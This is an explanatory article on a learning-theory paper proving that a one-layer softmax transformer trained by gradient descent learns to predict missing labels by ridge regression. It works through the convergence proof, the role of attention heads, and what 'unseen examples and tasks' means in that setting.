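# Yang, Huang, Liang and Chi on how trained transformers generalize in context

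## What did the paper ask, and what is its transformer given?

In-context learning is a trained language model's ability to do a new task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. For example, a model given a few French words with their English translations, then one more French word, will usually supply the English. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) named this ability in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They typically gave GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, between 10 and 100 worked examples and had it complete one more. They deliberately left open whether the model learns the task from the prompt or only recognises a pattern from its training.

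Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Representations*, study in-context learning in a transformer small enough for proofs. A transformer is the kind of neural network behind GPT-3. Its central operation, attention, combines information from different places in the prompt by weighted averaging. They prove that gradient descent, the standard training method, which reduces the error in many small steps, trains this transformer to fill in missing labels by ridge regression, which is least-squares fitting with a penalty on large coefficients. The work is learning theory, and they take no position in it on AI safety.

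The paper lists Tong Yang and Yuejie Chi at Carnegie Mellon University, Yu Huang at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, and Yingbin Liang at the Ohio State University. Chi has been a professor of statistics and data science at Yale since July 2025. Yang and colleagues first presented the work at TF2M, a workshop of the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), with an abstract that claimed generalization only to unseen examples. They posted *In-Context Learning with Representations* to the preprint server arXiv on 19 August 2024, with the claim extended to unseen tasks. The final version is in the main conference track of NeurIPS 2024, one of the field's largest conferences.

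### Regression as a test bed

It is hard to tell whether a given task is new to a large language model, because nobody can list everything in its training data. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, avoided this problem by training transformers from scratch on synthetic data. Each prompt uses a function drawn at random from a fixed class, such as the linear functions. The prompt lists some sampled inputs, each paired with the function's value, and ends with one further input, the query. A model in-context learns the class up to error ε if its prediction error at the query, usually the squared error, is at most ε on average over such prompts.

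Their main model had 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters, and they trained it on linear functions of 20 variables. Least squares recovers such a function exactly from 20 examples without noise. The transformer's normalized squared error was 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40. It could not have achieved this by recalling a function from training, because even the best match among the 32 million coefficient vectors it was trained on would have left an error of around 0.2.

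Garg and colleagues also looked at prompts with only ten examples, which infinitely many linear functions fit. The model's predictions were close to those of the function whose coefficient vector is the projection of the true one onto the directions that the examples cover. So a trained transformer can consistently pick out one of the functions that fit. Proving that training must produce this behavior requires a simpler model than theirs.

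Much of the theory since then has used simpler models on the same kind of problem. Regression remains a "very rewarding sandbox", according to *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning* (2026), and researchers still study small models. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, for example, Bai and Huang (2026) exactly solve the training dynamics of a single attention layer with a single head.

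### Copying, and where it runs out

Several early proofs about training dealt with linear attention, which leaves out the softmax. Softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to one, and practical transformers depend on it. *In-Context Convergence of Transformers* (Huang, Cheng and Liang, 2023) included it in the analysis. Huang and Liang later wrote the present paper with Yang and Chi.

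The inputs come from a fixed set of K vectors v_1, …, v_K, all of length one and at right angles to each other. The N inputs in a prompt and the query are each drawn at random from this set. The label of an input x is the inner product ⟨w, x⟩, with no noise, where w is a coefficient vector that changes from prompt to prompt. The transformer has one attention head, and its prediction is a weighted average of the labels in the prompt.

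At the start of training the weights are equal, so when the K vectors are about equally common, each gets about 1/K of the total. Suppose the query is v_k. Gradient descent raises the score of prompt inputs equal to v_k, and early on it does so about K times as fast as it changes the score of any other vector. The exponential inside the softmax turns this lead into a growing share of the weight, until nearly all of it sits on inputs identical to the query. The average is then close to ⟨w, v_k⟩, which is the right answer. (When one vector is far more common than the rest, training first has to push down the weight on that vector, but it ends in the same place.)

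The head copies the label of a prompt example that matches the query. This works even for coefficient vectors w that never came up in training, because finding the match doesn't depend on w. It fails when the prompt contains no match. The theorem therefore requires N to be at least a polynomial in K, so that each of the K possible query vectors appears in the prompt many times, about N/K. Even one appearance can require a long prompt. With 200 equally likely vectors, a prompt of 30 random draws lacks a match for the query about 86 percent of the time, and reducing that to 1 percent takes about 920 draws.

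When the twin is missing, even a better-trained head could not make use of the other labels in this setting. Huang and colleagues draw w with mean zero and identity covariance, and because the vectors are at right angles, the labels of any two different vectors are uncorrelated. No weighted sum of the other labels therefore improves on guessing zero. The only useful thing a linear predictor can do here is copy the twin's label, so studying any other behavior requires different data.

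### The question

Yang and colleagues observe that prompts in practice are often too short to contain the query's answer. They ask how a transformer can then use what the prompt does contain. They take the relevant content to be the function that produced the labels, which they call the template. A short prompt may not determine the template, so they also ask which template the transformer selects in that case and how good the choice is.

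A small case shows the difficulty. Suppose every template is a weighted sum of two basis functions, and the prompt has a single label, 3, for an input at which both basis functions equal 1. The coefficients (3, 0) reproduce this label exactly, as do (0, 3) and (1.5, 1.5). Now take a query at which the first basis function equals 1 and the second equals 0. The three templates predict 3, 0 and 1.5. The data cannot decide between them, so if the trained transformer gives a definite answer, the preference must come from training. (Ridge regression leans towards the third, which has the smallest coefficients in the sum-of-squares sense.)

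### The data

The data model is close to one that Guo and colleagues introduced in 2023. It starts with a dictionary of K distinct vectors v_1, …, v_K in d dimensions, each of length one, which are the only tokens the transformer handles. At most d of them can all be at right angles to each other, but the model doesn't require this, so K can be larger than d. In the paper's main experiments, K is 200 and d is 100.

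A fixed map f, the representation, turns each token into m numbers, one for each basis function. Yang and colleagues leave f almost unrestricted, and it can be highly non-linear. The transformer receives only the token v_k and never the features f(v_k). A task is a coefficient vector λ with m entries, and the label of token v_k in that task is

y_k = λᵀ( f(v_k) + ε_k ),

where ε_k is Gaussian noise, drawn afresh for each token, with variance τ in every entry. The template is the part without noise, λᵀf(v_k).

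The noise is added before the coefficients λ are applied, which is a little unusual. The resulting label noise has variance τ times the squared length of λ, so tasks with larger coefficients have noisier labels. In training, the entries of λ are independent with mean zero and variance one, so the label noise has variance mτ on average.

These assumptions also remove the obstacle in the previous set-up. The covariance between the labels of two different tokens is now the inner product of their feature vectors, f(v_j)ᵀf(v_k). When K is larger than m and no feature vector is zero, the vectors cannot all be at right angles to each other, so some labels must carry information about others. The main experiments have 200 tokens and only 20 basis functions, so the feature vectors overlap a lot, and the transformer can use this to predict labels.

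Each prompt gives the labels of the first N tokens of the dictionary, always in the same order, with N much smaller than K. These are the labelled tokens, and the other K − N are the unlabelled tokens. Only the N labels change from one prompt to the next. This differs from ordinary prompts and from the earlier set-ups, where the inputs were random too. An unlabelled token never appears among the prompt's labelled examples, even by chance, so the transformer cannot copy its label from them.

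The set-up doesn't require N to be smaller than m, so the analysis covers both the underdetermined prompts that motivate the paper and prompts with more labels than basis functions.

### The transformer and its loss

The model is a single attention layer with H heads. Its input is a table with one column per dictionary token, with the token's vector on top and its label underneath. For the unlabelled tokens there is a zero in the label's place. The output is a prediction for all K labels at once, and for token v_k it is

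ŷ_k = ⟨ y, Σ_h w_{h,k} softmax( Vᵀ Q_h v_k ) ⟩.

In this formula, V is the matrix whose columns are the N labelled tokens. Each head h has a d-by-d matrix Q_h, which gives each labelled token v_i a score v_iᵀQ_h v_k. Softmax turns these N scores into N positive weights that sum to one. Each pair of a head h and a dictionary token v_k also has its own number w_{h,k}, which multiplies all N weights and can enlarge them, shrink them or reverse their sign. Adding up over the heads gives one list of N weights for v_k. The vector y contains the N labels in the prompt, and the angle brackets denote the sum of the labels multiplied by their weights.

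In an example with two labels, 3 and 1, and two heads, the first head's softmax might give the weights 0.9 and 0.1, with a multiplier of 2, and the second's might give 0.2 and 0.8, with a multiplier of −1. The combined weights are then 1.6 and −0.6, so the prediction is 4.2. A single head could not produce these combined weights, because its weights always have the same sign.

Training adjusts the matrices Q_h and the multipliers w_{h,k}, which total 652,800 numbers in the paper's one-layer experiment (d = 100, K = 200, H = 64). Yang and colleagues hold everything else in the layer fixed. The scores depend only on the token vectors, each head averages only the labels, and the output matrix just adds the heads together. The model has no second layer and none of the feed-forward blocks that a full transformer puts between its attention layers.

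Such simplifications are common in this literature. Huang and colleagues made similar ones and also fixed the single multiplier at one, so every prediction in their model lies between the smallest and largest labels in the prompt. The trainable multipliers remove that restriction, but they tie the model to its dictionary. A vector outside the dictionary has no multipliers, so the formula yields no prediction for it.

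Because the scores ignore the labels and the labelled tokens are the same in every prompt, the N weights for token v_k are also the same in every prompt. After training, the transformer therefore amounts to a fixed N-by-K table of weights, with one column for each token in the dictionary, and every prediction is linear in the labels. The softmax makes the training process that produces this table non-linear, and therefore hard to analyse.

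The quantity that gradient descent reduces is the squared error over the entire dictionary,

L = ½ E[ (1/K) Σ_k ( ŷ_k − y_k )² ].

The expectation E is an exact average over the noise and all the coefficient vectors λ that the training distribution can produce, so in the theory there is no finite set of training tasks for the model to overfit. At test time the weights stay fixed, and the prompt comes from a new λ, possibly one that the training distribution could not produce.

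The sum over k includes both labelled and unlabelled tokens. For a labelled token, the model minimizes error by returning the label given in the prompt. For an unlabelled token, the loss compares the prediction with a label that is in the training data but not in the prompt. Gradient descent therefore repeatedly corrects the model on every token in the dictionary. An "unseen example" in this paper is a token whose label is missing from the prompt, even though the model was trained on that token.

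## Why does gradient descent reach the lowest possible loss?

The loss is not convex, because each prediction multiplies trainable numbers by softmax weights that are also trainable. Gradient descent could therefore stop at a point where the gradient is zero but the loss is above its minimum. Theorem 1 of *In-Context Learning with Representations* shows that this does not happen if the coefficients λ follow the training distribution described earlier and the heads' attention patterns differ enough, as defined below, at the start of training.

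All the multipliers w_{h,k} start at zero. They have a learning rate η_w, and the attention matrices Q_h have a separate one, η_Q. If both rates satisfy certain bounds, then after t steps

L(t) − L* ≤ ( 1 − η_w ζ₀ / (2K) )ᵗ ( L(0) − L* ).

Here L* is the lowest possible loss, and ζ₀ is a positive number that measures how varied the initial attention patterns are. The convergence is linear, meaning that the gap to the lowest loss shrinks by at least a fixed factor at every step. If the factor were 0.99, the gap would shrink at least tenfold about every 230 steps.

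### Turning the loss into a distance

The proof starts by removing the randomness. Let â_k be the list of N label weights that the transformer currently uses for token v_k, and let Z be the m-by-N table of the labelled tokens' features. Every label in a task uses the same λ, so for an unlabelled token the error is

ŷ_k − y_k = λᵀ( Zâ_k − f(v_k) + noise ).

Averaging the square over λ leaves the squared length of the vector in the brackets, because the entries of λ are independent with mean zero and variance one. Averaging over the noise as well gives the token's loss,

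L_k = ½ ( ‖Zâ_k − f(v_k)‖² + mτ‖â_k‖² + mτ ).

The term ‖Zâ_k − f(v_k)‖² is small when the weights rebuild the token's features out of the labelled tokens' features. The term mτ‖â_k‖² is the noise that the weights carry over from the prompt's labels, and it grows with the size of the weights. The remaining mτ comes from the noise in the token's own label, which no model could predict. The best weights are a compromise between rebuilding the features and keeping the noise down:

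a_k = ( ZᵀZ + mτI )⁻¹ Zᵀ f(v_k).

For a labelled token, copying the given label is best, so its column has a 1 in the token's position and zeros elsewhere. The K columns form the target matrix A.

Lemma 5 rewrites the whole loss in terms of the distance to this matrix:

L = L* + (1/2K) Σ_k ‖ Z̄( â_k − a_k ) ‖²,

where Z̄ is the square root of ZᵀZ + mτI. That matrix is the covariance matrix of the N labels in the prompt, so each term in the sum is the mean squared difference between the transformer's prediction and the one that the target column would give. (The paper's formula for L* leaves out the unavoidable mτ of the unlabelled tokens. It is a constant, so the slip has no effect on training.) The tasks and the noise have now disappeared, and what remains is to approximate a fixed table of numbers with softmax heads.

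For example, suppose two labelled tokens have the features (1, 0) and (0, 1), an unlabelled token has the features (1, −1), and mτ = 1. The label weights (1, −1) would reproduce the unlabelled token's features exactly, but the noise penalty halves these weights, so the target column is (0.5, −0.5).

One head cannot produce these mixed signs. It comes closest by putting nearly all its attention on one of the two labelled tokens. The token's loss is 1.5 when all weights are zero and 1 at the target, and a single head cannot bring it below 1.25. Two heads can reach the target. If their attention patterns are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), multipliers of 0.625 and −0.625 give exactly (0.5, −0.5). He et al. (2025) have since found such positive and negative heads in trained models.

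### Why random heads are enough

In the example, almost any two different attention patterns would have worked if the multipliers were adjusted to match. More generally, the H attention patterns for token v_k form the columns of an N-by-H table C_k. If this table has full row rank (its N rows are linearly independent), then for any target column, some choice of the token's H multipliers produces it exactly, without changing the attention.

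By Proposition 1, random initialization gives every C_k full row rank with probability one if H is at least N, the entries of each Q_h start as independent Gaussian numbers, and some single coordinate takes a different value in each of the N labelled tokens.

The argument is by contradiction. Suppose that one head's pattern had a positive chance of being a combination of N − 1 others. Then some fixed non-zero vector c would satisfy Σ_i c_i exp(s_i) = 0 with positive probability, where s_i is the head's score for labelled token i. If we fix all the randomness except the one Gaussian number that multiplies the coordinate in which the tokens differ, the left-hand side is a sum of exponentials in that number with different exponents. Such a sum can be zero at only finitely many points, and a Gaussian number equals one of them with probability zero, which contradicts the assumption.

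The exponential is essential because the raw scores v_iᵀQ_h v_k lie in a space of at most d dimensions. If a prompt has more than d labels, a table of raw scores cannot have full row rank, however many heads there are.

The condition about a single coordinate is stricter than necessary, because it is enough for the tokens to be distinct. Three tokens that each have a 1 in a different place and zeros elsewhere are distinct but violate the condition, since every coordinate has the same value in at least two of them. However, rotating the token space doesn't change the distribution of a Gaussian Q_h, and any set of distinct tokens can be rotated so that they all differ in the first coordinate.

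The theorem assumes that the table B_k = Z̄C_k has full row rank. When there is noise (τ > 0), Z̄ is invertible, so B_k has full row rank whenever C_k does. When there is no noise and the prompt has more labels than basis functions, Z̄ is singular and the assumption fails for any set of heads, so the theorem doesn't cover that case.

### From full rank to fast descent

Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016), in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, give a short proof that two properties of a function f together produce linear convergence. One is smoothness, which means that the gradient changes by at most M times the distance moved. A step of size 1/M then lowers the function by at least ‖∇f‖²/(2M), because the slope cannot change much before the step ends. The other is the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality,

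½‖∇f‖² ≥ μ( f − f* ),

for some positive μ, where f* is the lowest value. It says that the gradient can be small only if the function is already close to its minimum. Combining the two, each step removes at least a fraction μ/M of the remaining gap. Convexity is not needed. For example, x² + 3 sin²x is not convex but satisfies the PL inequality with μ = 1/32.

The transformer's loss cannot satisfy the inequality everywhere. Heads that start out identical receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and never produce mixed signs. Yang and colleagues prove the inequality only along the path that training takes. The gradient with respect to token v_k's multipliers is

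(1/K) B_kᵀ Z̄( â_k − a_k ),

and when B_k has full row rank, this is zero only if the weights already equal the target column. The constant ζ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of B_kB_kᵀ at the start of training, taken over all K tokens. As long as that eigenvalue never falls below ζ₀/2, the PL inequality holds with μ = ζ₀/(2K). Multiplied by the step size η_w, this is the fraction in the theorem.

The two-head example shows how much ζ₀ affects the speed of training. Suppose the attention stays fixed at (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), and gradient descent trains only the multipliers for the unlabelled token's loss, with a step size of 0.25. In the first three steps, the multipliers move from 0 to ±0.2, ±0.336 and ±0.428, approaching ±0.625. Each step removes 54 percent of the remaining gap between the loss and its minimum. With the more similar patterns (0.55, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.55), matching the target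 column requires multipliers of ±5, and each step removes only 1 percent of the gap.

### Keeping the attention patterns in place

The argument so far is circular. The loss falls quickly if the attention patterns keep their full rank, and they keep full rank if the matrices Q_h don't move far. That depends on the loss falling quickly, since the gradients shrink as the loss does.

An induction over the training steps avoids this circularity. Suppose that up to some step the multipliers have stayed within a given bound, the smallest eigenvalue has stayed above ζ₀/2, and the gap has shrunk at the claimed rate. The gradient with respect to Q_h is at most a constant times the square root of the gap, so the successive changes in Q_h are bounded by a geometric series, which has a finite sum. If the learning rates make that sum small enough, the eigenvalue is still above ζ₀/2 at the next step. A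 similar sum bounds the multipliers, which makes the loss smooth along the path. Smoothness and the PL inequality then imply that the gap shrinks at the claimed rate at the next step too.

*Global Convergence of Deep Networks with One Wide Layer* (Nguyen and Mondelli, 2020) uses the same approach for ordinary deep networks, and Yang and colleagues take a lemma from it. Its proof requires one layer to have at least as many neurons as there are training examples. Yang and colleagues instead require at least as many attention heads as there are labels in a prompt.

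### Which parts do the learning?

The theorem requires the learning rate η_w to be much larger than η_Q. Let γ² be the ratio η_w/η_Q. Combining the paper's bounds shows that no attention matrix ever moves further than a constant divided by γ², while the bound on the multipliers does not depend on γ. The theorem requires γ to be large enough for the attention patterns to stay close to their random initial values. The paper's main one-layer experiment has 30 labels per prompt and Gaussian features. By a rough calculation that assumes little noise, the required ratio in that setting is tens of thousands or more, even with the most favorable possible ζ₀.

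The proof can therefore be read as showing that the attention supplies a fixed set of random patterns and the multipliers do most of the fitting. Yang and colleagues don't describe their result this way, but other steps of the proof support this reading. The lower bound on the gradient uses only the multipliers' part of it. If Q_h stayed fixed, the loss would be a convex quadratic in the multipliers, and gradient descent would reach the same L* at least as fast as the theorem guarantees.

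Earlier papers had already analyzed models of this kind. In *What Can a Single Attention Layer Learn?*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2023) studied an attention layer that keeps its query and key matrices, which determine the attention scores, at random values and trains only the value matrices. They replaced softmax with another activation, but training their model with a convex loss is also a convex problem. In *Unraveling the Gradient Descent Dynamics of Transformers*, Song, Han and colleagues (2024) proved that gradient descent on the value weights alone brings a wide enough one-layer softmax transformer to its lowest loss. They proved a similar result for training all the weights, but remarked that this left the role of the query and key weights unclear. When they trained only the query weights, the guarantee no longer held for softmax.

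The large ratio γ² also has a known drawback. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) showed in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* that almost any model whose output starts near zero can be trained quickly if its output is scaled up enough. In what they called lazy training, the parameters hardly move, and the model behaves like its linear approximation around the starting point. Yang and colleagues start with an output of exactly zero, and when they rescale the multipliers to give all parameters the same learning rate, γ becomes this kind of scale factor. In experiments by Chizat and colleagues, image-recognition networks performed worse when trained this way, which suggests that lazy training does not explain the success of practical networks.

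This is relevant to the claim that the transformer learns a representation. The paper calls f "a feature extractor that will be learned by the transformer", and its table of related work gives the paper a tick for representation learning. According to the caption, the tick means that the labels come from an unknown feature map, which is a property of the data. The trained model contains an approximation of A, which depends on the features only through their inner products f(v_i)ᵀf(v_k). Rotating all the feature vectors together would leave A unchanged, so nobody could recover the individual basis functions from the trained weights.

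On the reading above, the information about each token's features ends up mainly in that token's own H multipliers. These multipliers are more like a lookup table for the dictionary than a feature map that could be applied to a new input. In *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2023) instead constructed transformers that first compute the features of each input and then do regression on them, but they did not prove that training finds these transformers.

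Random attention weights can also work well in practice. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) trained language models with frozen random query and key weights. These models retrieved the value paired with a given key with 97 percent accuracy, compared with 100 percent for a standard transformer. They could still adapt their attention because the layers that feed into the frozen weights were trainable. When Dong and colleagues instead fixed one random attention pattern for all inputs, accuracy fell to 11 percent. Fixed patterns are enough in Yang and colleagues' task because the labelled tokens never change.

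The theorem gives sufficient conditions, so it doesn't show that the attention matrices stay fixed under other training methods. The paper also doesn't report how much they changed in its experiments.

### How many heads?

A table with H columns has rank at most H, so it cannot have full row rank when H is smaller than N. The proof therefore needs at least one head for every labelled example, which means at least 1,000 heads for a prompt with 1,000 examples.

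Representing the target matrix can take far fewer heads than the proof needs. If the dictionary vectors are linearly independent, a suitable Q_h can produce any scores. Two heads can then come arbitrarily close to any target matrix. For each token, one head spreads its attention over the labelled tokens with positive target weights and the other over those with negative weights. This construction isn't available in general in the main experiments, because 200 vectors in 100 dimensions cannot be linearly independent. The proof needs the additional heads so that random patterns are enough.

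Yang and colleagues also conclude from their rate that more heads make training slower, but the theorem alone doesn't establish this. The rate depends on the product of η_w and ζ₀. The theorem requires η_w to shrink at least in proportion to 1/H, but adding a head can raise ζ₀ and never lowers it. The theorem's conditions also imply that the guaranteed progress per step is at most 1/(2√2 N) of the gap, or about 1.2 percent for 30 labels.

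The paper's experiments on the number of heads used Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter, with a learning rate of 0.0001, so they test the theorem's conclusions under a different training method. In the one-layer model with N = 30, the loss leveled off far above its minimum with fewer than 30 heads, but kept falling slowly with exactly 30. This agrees well with the condition H ≥ N, even though Adam was free to reshape the attention patterns. With 400 heads, training became unstable and the loss diverged. That doesn't contradict the theorem, which would have required a smaller learning rate for so many heads.

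Yang and colleagues also trained a standard four-layer transformer with various numbers of heads, for 100 seconds each. Four heads gave the lowest final training loss. Models with 32 or 64 heads completed fewer steps in that time, and their loss also fell more slowly. Yang and colleagues attribute the success of so few heads to the greater expressive power of deeper models. The results are only loosely comparable to those of the one-layer model, where every head has its own full 100-by-100 matrix. In a standard transformer, the heads divide a fixed width between them. The width here is 256, so each of 64 heads would have only 4 dimensions.

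Theorem 1 doesn't apply to four layers. In *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026), Goel, Soltanolkotabi and Bartlett gave what they believe is the first proof that any number of softmax attention layers trained together converge to the lowest loss. Their proof also covers finite training data, whereas Yang and colleagues assume exact averages. But it relies on a specially designed optimizer, and the task is a single fixed linear regression, so the model has nothing to learn in context.

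## What does the trained transformer predict for examples and tasks it has not seen?

Theorem 2 of *In-Context Learning with Representations* describes the one-layer model's output after enough training. For a labelled token, the model returns the label in the prompt. For an unlabelled token v_k, it predicts λ̂ᵀf(v_k), where λ̂ is the coefficient vector that minimizes

Σ_i ( y_i − λᵀf(v_i) )² + mτ‖λ‖².

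The sum runs over the N labelled tokens, so this is ridge regression on their features with a penalty of mτ. (The paper divides the whole expression by 2N, which doesn't change where the minimum lies.) The theorem holds for any new task whose coefficient vector has length at most B, and B can be any number.

### From label weights to ridge regression

Training brings the model's table of label weights close to the target matrix A, so the prediction for v_k approaches the sum of the labels weighted by the column a_k. Setting the derivative of the ridge objective to zero gives λ̂ = (ZZᵀ + mτI)⁻¹Zy. The two expressions agree because Z(ZᵀZ + mτI) and (ZZᵀ + mτI)Z both multiply out to ZZᵀZ + mτZ. Moving the inverses across,

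yᵀa_k = f(v_k)ᵀ Z( ZᵀZ + mτI )⁻¹ y = f(v_k)ᵀ ( ZZᵀ + mτI )⁻¹ Zy = f(v_k)ᵀλ̂.

The transformer computes only the left-hand side, a weighted sum of labels, and never calculates λ̂. Because the labelled tokens never change, gradient descent can build the effect of the inverse matrix into the weights.

Yang and colleagues prove that training reaches the ridge predictions, but their model needs to solve only one regression problem, with different labels each time. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) had constructed a transformer that carries out ridge regression on whatever inputs the prompt contains. It updates its solution one example at a time, using a fixed number of layers for each. Their construction did not show that training would reach the ridge predictions, though they also found that the later layers of trained transformers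 contain enough information to recover the least-squares coefficient vector.

The fixed table also explains why the theorem covers tasks outside the training distribution. After t steps the table still differs slightly from A, and the model's output differs from the ridge prediction by that discrepancy multiplied by the labels. The new λ affects only the labels. Half the mean squared difference over the dictionary is at most

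( L(t) − L* ) ‖y‖² / (mτ),

and with high probability over the noise, ‖y‖ is at most B times a constant. Since L(t) − L* shrinks by a fixed factor at every step, a larger B requires only a few more steps. If the factor were 0.99, coefficient vectors ten times as long would take about 460 extra steps to reach the same guarantee.

### A prompt that leaves the template open

The earlier example of an ambiguous prompt had two basis functions and a single label, 3, for a token with features (1, 1). Suppose the dictionary also contains two unlabelled tokens, with features (1, 0) and (0, 1), and τ = 0.5, so that mτ = 1. Each unlabelled token has a target weight of 1/(2 + 1) = 1/3, so the model predicts 1/3 × 3 = 1 for both. The corresponding ridge coefficients are λ̂ = (1, 1).

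Without noise, the penalty would vanish and the model would use the coefficients (1.5, 1.5), the shortest vector that fits the label exactly. Akyürek and colleagues found that deeper transformers trained on noiseless linear functions also use the shortest vector that fits exactly. With noise, part of the label 3 is probably accidental, so the prediction moves towards zero. The template with coefficients (1, 1) has the value 2 at the labelled token, but the model still returns the given label, 3, there. Its three outputs, 3, 1 and 1, therefore don't all come from one template.

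Now suppose the true λ is (3, 0) and the given label has no noise. The template's values at the unlabelled tokens are 3 and 0. The model is wrong by 2 on one and by 1 on the other, but it matches ridge regression exactly, so the error that Theorem 2 bounds is zero. The theorem guarantees agreement with ridge regression but doesn't limit how far the predictions are from the true values.

No other method could have done reliably better, because the prompt contains information only about the sum of the two coefficients, not their difference. If λ were (10, −10), again with no noise, the label would be 0 and the model would predict 0 for both tokens, whose true values are 10 and −10. Allowing longer coefficient vectors in the theorem therefore allows larger errors in the part of the template that the prompt does not reveal.

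### Unseen examples

According to the abstract of *In-Context Learning with Representations*, the transformer can "generalize to both unseen examples and tasks". This claim is substantive for the unseen examples, which are the unlabelled tokens. In the example above, the model uses the overlap between (1, 1) and (1, 0) to predict 1 from a label of 3.

However, training included the correct labels of these same tokens. The transformer is like a film service whose past customers have all rated the same 200 films. If the service asks every new customer to rate the same 30 of those films, it can usefully predict their ratings of the other 170. But it has no basis for predicting anyone's opinion of a new film that no past customer has rated. A token outside the dictionary, which has no multipliers, is like the new film.

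The model also depends on which tokens have labels. Suppose that after training, a prompt labels the second token, with features (1, 0), instead of the first. Softmax always gives a single labelled token a weight of one, so the model multiplies the new label by the same numbers as before, 1 when predicting for the first token and 1/3 for each of the others. For the third token, with features (0, 1), it predicts a third of the second token's label, although the best multiplier is zero because their features are at right angles. For the second token itself, it predicts a third of the label given in the prompt. With more labelled tokens, the attention scores would change too, but nothing in training would make the resulting weights suit a new set of labelled tokens.

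Ordinary in-context learning involves both kinds of change, since a person writing a prompt can choose different examples each time and ask about an input nobody anticipated. Theorem 2 covers new labels for a fixed set of examples and questions. For related models, Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* that trained softmax attention can do no better than random guessing on some new inputs.

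### Unseen tasks

An unseen task is a new coefficient vector λ applied to the same m basis functions. The training distribution may be much narrower than the set of tasks the theorem covers. In the two-function example, training could use only the tasks (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), all equally likely. The entries of λ are then independent with mean zero and variance one, which satisfies the paper's assumption. With this training distribution, λ = (3, 0) is an unseen task.

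Training on these four tasks produces the same table as training on Gaussian coefficients. For any predictor linear in the labels, the average squared error depends only on the means, variances and covariances of the coefficients, a fact that *Asymptotics of Ridge (less) Regression under General Source Condition* (2020) also uses to identify the best ridge estimator. The one-layer model therefore cannot specialize in the four tasks, even when that would lower its error.

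Suppose the label is 6. A predictor based on the four possibilities would put almost all its probability on λ = (1, 1) and predict a value very close to 1 for each unlabelled token. The transformer predicts 2, which is less accurate if the task is one of the four but more accurate if it is the new task (3, 3), whose values are both 3. The transformer can handle unseen tasks because its predictions are linear in the labels, and it needs no evidence from the prompt that the task is unfamiliar.

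The basis functions limit this ability. In every template in the example, the value at the first token equals the sum of the values at the other two. A function with the values 3, 5 and 5 breaks this rule, so no λ can represent it. Given a label of 3, the model still predicts 1 and 1 for the other two tokens.

Yang and colleagues tested both claims in their main experiment, which had 20 basis functions and 30 labels per prompt. They trained the one-layer model with 64 heads and a standard four-layer transformer with 8 heads on 10,000 tasks with standard Gaussian coefficients. They then tested the models on 200 new tasks from the same distribution and on 200 tasks whose coefficients had mean 1 and variance 4. The test error was the mean squared difference between the model's output and the ridge prediction, over all 200 tokens.

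For both models, the training loss and both test errors fell similarly during training. The error was higher on the shifted tasks. Much of that increase probably comes from the larger labels. The squared length of λ averages 100 in the shifted set and 20 in the original, so the squared labels are on average about five times as large, and the same discrepancy in the weights produces about five times the error.

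The one-layer result agrees well with Theorem 2. The four-layer result goes beyond the theorem and suggests that the prediction rule is not peculiar to the simplified model, since a four-layer transformer can combine labels non-linearly and doesn't have to end up near ridge regression. But the experiment compared both models with ridge regression, not with the true labels. It also used more labels than basis functions, so without noise the prompts would generally have determined the template. The experiment therefore doesn't test the underdetermined case that motivated the paper.

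### Is mτ the right penalty?

Yang and colleagues also evaluate the transformer's choice of template by comparing it with what they call the best prediction one could hope for. This benchmark also returns the given labels and uses ridge regression for the rest, but its penalty is Nτ.

They reason that a candidate λ should reproduce the given labels on average when fresh noise is added to each labelled token's features. The expected squared error on each label is then the ordinary squared error plus τ‖λ‖², which adds up to a penalty of Nτ over N labels. On this view, the transformer acts as if the noise level were mτ/N instead of τ. It would shrink the coefficients too much and underfit when N is smaller than m, and shrink them too little and fit the noise when N is larger. They conclude that the closer N is to m, "the better the transformer's prediction will be".

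The loss formula from the proof of convergence contradicts this conclusion. According to that formula, only the target matrix A reaches the lowest loss L*. The benchmark is linear in the labels too, so it corresponds to another table of weights, and its expected loss cannot be lower than L*. A penalty of mτ is therefore the best that a predictor linear in the labels can achieve on the training distribution, whether N is smaller or larger than m.

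The example allows a direct comparison. If the second token's prediction is a times the given label, its expected squared error over the training distribution is

3a² − 2a + 2.

The transformer's weight of 1/3 gives an error of 1.667. The benchmark's penalty is Nτ = 0.5, so its weight is 1/(2 + 0.5) = 0.4 and its error is 1.68. Guessing zero gives an error of 2. Each error includes 1 for the noise in the token's own label. N is smaller than m here, so the transformer should be underfitting according to the paper, but using the benchmark's weight slightly increases the error.

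The benchmark's objective adds independent noise to the features of every example, even though the labels in the prompt already contain noise. This would suit a predictor that had to work with corrupted features, but the model predicts from clean ones. As a result of the added noise, the benchmark's penalty grows with the prompt, and it keeps shrinking the coefficients however long the prompt is. If the features were independent with variance one and τ were 0.5, the benchmark's coefficients would approach two thirds of their true values as the number of different labelled tokens in the prompt grew. With a fixed penalty of mτ, they would approach the true values.

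The benchmark is the better choice for some tasks. The best weight on the label is 0.4 if the two coefficients in the example are always equal, and zero if they are always opposite, because the label then carries only noise. The training distribution includes both kinds of task and everything between them, and the best compromise is a weight of 1/3. Under the shifted distribution from the experiment, where positive coefficients are more common, the best weight would be 6/17, or about 0.353. Using 1/3 instead would raise the expected error by less than 0.1 percent.

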